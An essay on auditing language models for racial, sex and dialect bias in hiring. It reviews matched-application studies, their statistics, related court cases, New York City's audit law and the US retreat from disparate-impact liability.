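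GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either metric. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores. With that instruction, some models switched from correctly answering that women were overrepresented in an occupation to answering that neither sex was.

Those models are now old, but in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, on the questions about values. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. So they had each model decide whether the situation called for different treatment before it answered the question. This method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though a competing method showed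 the model sample questions from the same set. The result supports their explanation, but prompting a model to consider different treatment could raise DiffAware scores by itself.

On the questions about values, a high score means agreement with the researchers. One set asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black Americans in certain occupations, and counts "yes" as correct where they are underrepresented. Many people would dispute that answer, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept. People can agree on the facts about representation and still disagree about whether favouring one group would wrong members of another.

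The right treatment may also depend on the kind of group. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) criticises researchers for measuring racism, sexism, ableism and ageism in the same way. For example, an employer that sets a timed test should usually ignore an applicant's race, but may need to give a blind applicant more time. If a tester removed the mention of blindness and the system stopped granting extra time, that change would show that the system was working properly.

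## Audits that use invented people

Removing the mention of blindness from an application and running it through a system again is a small audit. Long before language models existed, social scientists audited employers in a similar way. They sent out two copies of an application that differed only in the name or another sign of group membership, and counted the replies. The applicants were invented, so an employer who ignored them denied nobody a job. When researchers audit a language model this way, the vacancy is usually invented too. Anyone who thinks that discrimination requires harm has to explain what such an audit finds.

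### From employers to models

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit of employers, in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with typically white names got 50 per cent more callbacks in that audit, or about one for every ten applications, compared with one for every fifteen with typically Black names. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported on an audit in which they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The callback gap between the two groups of names was 1.6 percentage points when they compared applications to the same employer for the same kind of job.

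An employer that calls back only one of two matched applicants may have run out of interview slots, so a single pair is very little evidence about that employer. Kline and his co-authors sent roughly 770 applications per company, which was enough to detect differences between companies. They found that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost.

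An auditor can change a name without changing the qualifications, but names suggest more than race. In 2017, the sociologist Michael Gaddis found that people recognise a name as Black more readily if less educated Black mothers often choose it. An employer who reacts to such a name may be reacting partly to class. Hu's question about what else changes along with the trait applies here too.

Automated screening was already causing concern before employers used language models for it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Auditing a model is easier in most ways than auditing an employer, because it wastes no recruiter's time and the auditor sees the decision on both versions under identical conditions. But the auditor has to write the instructions that an employer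 would have written, and the audit includes no recruiter who could overrule the model.

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the age, sex and race of the person in each. Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favour of women and people who weren't white than in favour of a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. Race and sex had smaller effects when the researchers suggested them only through a name.

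### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues closely followed the design of Kline's audit. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Each model received one application at a time and output "yes" or "no" to a callback. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, so the same application should always get the same answer.

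Only pairs with different answers count towards the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a callback, *c* the number in which only the Black-named one does, and *n* the number of all pairs:

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To see whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

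χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Here χ² is 509² / 1,396, or about 186.

None of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The table shows results for five of the models, with positive numbers indicating a preference for white or male names and negative numbers a preference for Black or female names.

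| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in the later stages of training caused it. The evidence for a reversal is thin because they tested only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0, also released that year, already favoured women and people who weren't white.

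Decisions in opposite directions also cancel out in the gap. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs. We can calculate from these figures that it called back only the white-named candidate in about 1,460 pairs, more than the 953 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the gap against Black names. Some of these decisions may have nothing to do with race, since a model can react to a particular name for no reason that anyone could state. The audit can show that race mattered on average, but not in which pairs it mattered.

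### Audits that disagree

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several other audits, whose results differ. One found that models gave worse advice about people with names typical of women and racial minorities, and the worst about Black women. Another, with over 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. A third found that models favoured white over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, but that this varied unpredictably with the prompt's wording.

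The same summary describes an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. They registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from picking striking results afterwards. They made 36 comparisons, of which we would expect one or two to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none remained significant. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them mattered about as much as changing the names did.

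There seems to be no general answer to whether language models disadvantage people with minority names. The most recent results give less reason than older ones to expect a large gap against Black names, but an employer can learn about its own system only by testing it.

### Dialect

The evidence about dialect is less reassuring. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. In one experiment, the models had to sentence a murderer based on a single text the murderer had written. They chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the writers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of the writers of standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) explains that models which described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned race still judged people harshly for the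 dialect. The contrast was greatest in the newer models, which developers had trained with human feedback.

Later models still show this bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked models for judgments about housing based on four varieties of English, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias linked to both race and the variety's prestige. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly. This matters for hiring because shortlisting involves comparing people. But the study measured which stereotypes a model associates with a dialect, not how much they would affect real decisions.

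A model that reacts to dialect may therefore pass every test that changes only names. Hiding names may not help either, since models can detect applicants' demographic groups from the prose of résumés without names, according to the summary in the pain-management study. It is harder to say whether the reaction to dialect is direct discrimination, because some people who speak African American English aren't Black and many Black people don't speak it. An employer might also have a reason to care how a copy editor writes, but no such reason applies when deciding a murderer's sentence.

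### Results that favour a disadvantaged group

If a model gives callbacks to Black-named candidates and turns down identical white-named ones, it discriminates against white people in the descriptive sense, at least on the causal reading. Race is socially salient whichever group the model favors. US employment law doesn't distinguish between the two cases either. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

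It is less obvious that favoring Black names is wrong. On Moreau's account, a slight preference for Black names doesn't push white people into a lower position in society. On the desert-prioritarian version of the harm-based account, each lost job is a harm but may count for less if the person who loses it is better off. Gao and colleagues think a preference in either direction is unacceptable, because a screening system should treat people equally.

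Affirmative action seems a weak defence of the preferences found in these audits. An employer that favours a disadvantaged group can say why, how strongly, and when it will stop. These preferences vary from 3 points to almost nothing between models that an employer might buy for the same task, and apparently no employer chose them. They might still spread opportunities more evenly, but someone who lost a callback because of them could fairly ask who had decided on the policy, and the employer might not know it had one.

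### What an auditor finds when nobody is rejected

During the test, the model doesn't discriminate against anyone, because the candidates don't exist. The harm rate would also be zero, because a judge wouldn't find the word "no" offensive.

We could say that the auditor has discovered a discriminatory policy. A shop with a sign refusing service to Roma has such a policy even on days when no Roma come. A model that always gives the same answer to the same application will treat a real applicant just as it treated the invented one. To that extent, the audit is better evidence about a model than about an employer, who might have answered differently on another day.

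But the policy an auditor discovers may differ from the one an employer applies, because the answers depend on the model, its instructions, and whether it rates or ranks candidates. A policy also doesn't treat anyone worse until someone applies it. In Parr's example, a hiring committee planned to discriminate against Marta if the sun shone, but it rained, so the committee didn't carry out its plan. A biased model that is never used outside a laboratory is similar, except that nobody even planned to use it on anyone.

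A defender of the harm-based account would probably compare the audit to a crash test. The dummies can't be hurt, but the test reveals a danger to future passengers, just as the audit reveals a danger to future applicants. We can estimate the size of that danger. Suppose an employer had used GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 real applicants with typically Black names, and it had behaved as it did in the audit. About 400 of them would have missed a callback that they would have received with a white name, and about 180 would have received one that they would have missed with a white name. If one callback in ten led to a job, roughly 40 people would have missed out on jobs and 18 would have gained them.

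This explains why audits are worth doing before a system goes into use. It also means that whether the finding shows a danger of harm depends on who will apply. If every applicant already had a better job, as in one version of Leila's case, using the model would not risk making anyone worse off overall. A crash test would find no fault in a car that could not injure its passengers, but the audit would still produce the same result. Many people would still object to using the model, though those who accept "no harm, no wrong" would not. The audit can't settle this disagreement, since both sides agree about what the model does.

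Perhaps the treatment is wrong regardless of its consequences. This view has some appeal for audits of employers, because an employer who throws away an invented Black applicant's résumé believes he is rejecting a real person and deliberates just as he would about one. He is a little like a man who shoots into an empty bed, believing that his enemy is asleep in it. But the enemy is a real person whom the man meant to kill. The Racist Voter case also involves a real applicant, who can complain about the vote. An invented applicant can't complain of anything, so at most the employer has attempted a wrong.

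An audit of a language model that uses invented people does not show even attempted discrimination, because a model without attitudes attempts nothing and the researcher who typed in the names did not want to exclude anyone. But the audit can change what is permissible afterward. On Eidelson's account, a company that knows the results and uses the model anyway may wrong applicants whom it would not have wronged without that knowledge.

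Of the three, "policy" most accurately describes what an auditor observes, provided that the term includes the instructions and how the model is used. The risk of harm is usually the main reason to care about such a policy.

### Courts and people who lost nothing

Courts have had to decide similar questions because a plaintiff usually has to show an injury. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester for a fair-housing group, asked about flats near Richmond, Virginia. The company told her it had none, but told a white tester it had some. Coleman didn't want a flat and may well have expected the lie. The US Supreme Court still let her sue, since the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right not to be misinformed about housing because of their race. The white tester couldn't sue on that ground because the company had told him the truth.

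In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian* (2000), a federal appeals court similarly let two Black testers sue over jobs they didn't want. These decisions come close to treating discrimination as an injury in itself. But they don't settle what makes discrimination wrong, because a legislature can create a right for many reasons, including the rule-based one Arneson suggests. The testers were also real people who could sue, while an applicant invented for a résumé can't bring a claim.

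The Supreme Court has since become stricter about injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The others had faced a risk that never came about, which wasn't enough for damages, though the court accepted that a serious risk could justify an order to prevent the harm. A biased model that no employer has used would be in much the same position as the reports the company never sent.

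Under European law, there can be discrimination without a victim. A director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors, said publicly that he wouldn't hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although it couldn't name anyone the firm had turned away. In 2008, the European Court of Justice held that the statement itself was direct discrimination because it was likely to deter people from applying. Feryn then had to prove that its actual hiring was different. In 2020, the court applied the same reasoning to a lawyer who had said on the radio that he would never employ gay people, although his firm wasn't hiring at the time.

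The European court's reasoning relies on both a policy and the risk that announcing it will keep people away, even if nobody can identify them. This reasoning may not extend to a secret policy. A language model's bias isn't announced, so it deters nobody if only an auditor knows about it. Once the audit results are public, though, people with disfavored names might stop applying to companies that use the model.

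*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) concerned how much harm a worker has to show in a discrimination claim. A new commander transferred Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, because he wanted a man in her job. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular hours and take-home car. Lower courts had required a significant disadvantage, but the Supreme Court required only "some harm" to a term or condition of her employment. In philosophers' terms, a local harm is enough, even a small one, and the court didn't ask whether Muldrow's life went worse overall.

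Justice Kavanaugh would have gone further and required no separate proof of harm when someone is moved because of her sex. He wrote, "The discrimination is harm." Slavny and Parr object to this broad use of "harm." A judge may have a better excuse for it than a philosopher, because he has to fit his conclusion to the words earlier courts have used. But even the broad use helps only a real employee whose treatment has changed.

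### What New York City requires

New York City takes another approach to finding bias. Since July 2023, an employer there that uses software to make or substantially assist hiring decisions has needed an independent audit of it from within the past year, and has had to publish a summary. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

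scoring rate = share of the group whose score is above the median for all applicants

If 54 per cent of white men, the group with the highest rate, and 36 per cent of Black women score above the median, the ratio for Black women is 36 / 54, or about 0.67. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

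These city audits normally use records of real applicants, and allow test data only if there are too few records, so they find different things from matched applications. They can detect the effect of career gaps, which a change of name would miss. They cannot detect the bias of a model like the warehouse's System 3, whose gains and losses cancel out. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation of the law, and notes that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

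### The retreat from disparate impact

The city's ratios come from the law on disparate impact, the American name for indirect discrimination, and the US government is now trying to limit that law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). According to the opinion, unequal effects can make an employer liable under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, only if they point to "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

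The opinion declares the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which contain the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional. It would also presume that hiring tests are job-related, and require anyone who sues to show which practice caused the gap and which equally effective practice would cause a smaller one. On this view, unequal harm to a group is evidence of discrimination but is never itself discrimination. That is close to Eidelson's view of what discrimination is, but not to his view of what the law should forbid.

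Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC planned to withdraw parts of the guidelines in November 2026, but no final rule had appeared when National Law Review described the plan. In July, the commission voted 2–1 to propose that companies no longer send it yearly figures on the race and sex of their workers (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). New York's law takes its racial categories from the form companies use to report these figures, so the city may have to define its own.

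The opinion doesn't change Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible.

If this policy lasts, matched applications may become more important as evidence than impact ratios, because they isolate a cause, as the opinion requires, and test whether a decision depends on race. Under the opinion's reasoning, an employer that stops names from affecting its system's decisions seems safer than one that adjusts scores to equalize results between groups, since the opinion treats such balancing as intentional discrimination. It is less clear how the opinion applies when names affect a model's output without anyone intending it.

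### Workday and the search for an injury

The lawsuit against Workday depends partly on what counts as an injury. In May 2025, a federal court provisionally let people over 40 join together in an age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court didn't think the applicants' different qualifications mattered at that stage. Their common injury was being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates." On this reasoning, all hundred applicants whom models rejected for their names would have a claim, not only the ten who would otherwise have got the job.

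More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. On November 10, 2026, the company asked the judge to split up the group, and the March 2027 hearing will also cover that request. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to Workday. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

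That comparison is weaker than it sounds. People don't get most of the jobs they apply for, so we would expect similar complaints about both sets of employers even if the features changed some decisions. But Workday has a point about the missing link, because showing that software discriminated against a particular person requires showing at least that it assessed her.

Workday also says that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge allowed a claim that the technology can screen out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment. Both statements could be true, because a program can ignore disability itself and still penalize an employment gap caused by a year in hospital.

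Another suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, avoids the problem by alleging a different kind of wrong. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the suit relies on consumer-report law, and that the issue is whether a company that scores applicants has duties of disclosure that it failed to meet. Like Coleman's claim, it concerns information that people had a right to, and no applicant has to prove that she would have got the job.

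### Running real applications again

An audit with invented people can show that a model's decisions change with a name or dialect, how often they change, and in whose favour, but only for one model, one set of instructions and one kind of job. Even if the audit finds no change, the model may still react to something the auditor didn't vary. Finding a change also doesn't establish that any employer's system behaves the same way.

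An employer could test for effects on real applicants by rerunning their applications in its own system, with its own settings, changing only the names. Suppose Leila missed the shortlist, but her application makes it under a different name every time the employer repeats the test. The employer would then have good evidence that she missed the interview because of her name, which an average over invented candidates could not provide. Someone would still have to ask her whether missing it left her worse off. Whether anyone wronged her depends on what the employer knew when it used the system, and after this test it could no longer plead ignorance if it kept using it.
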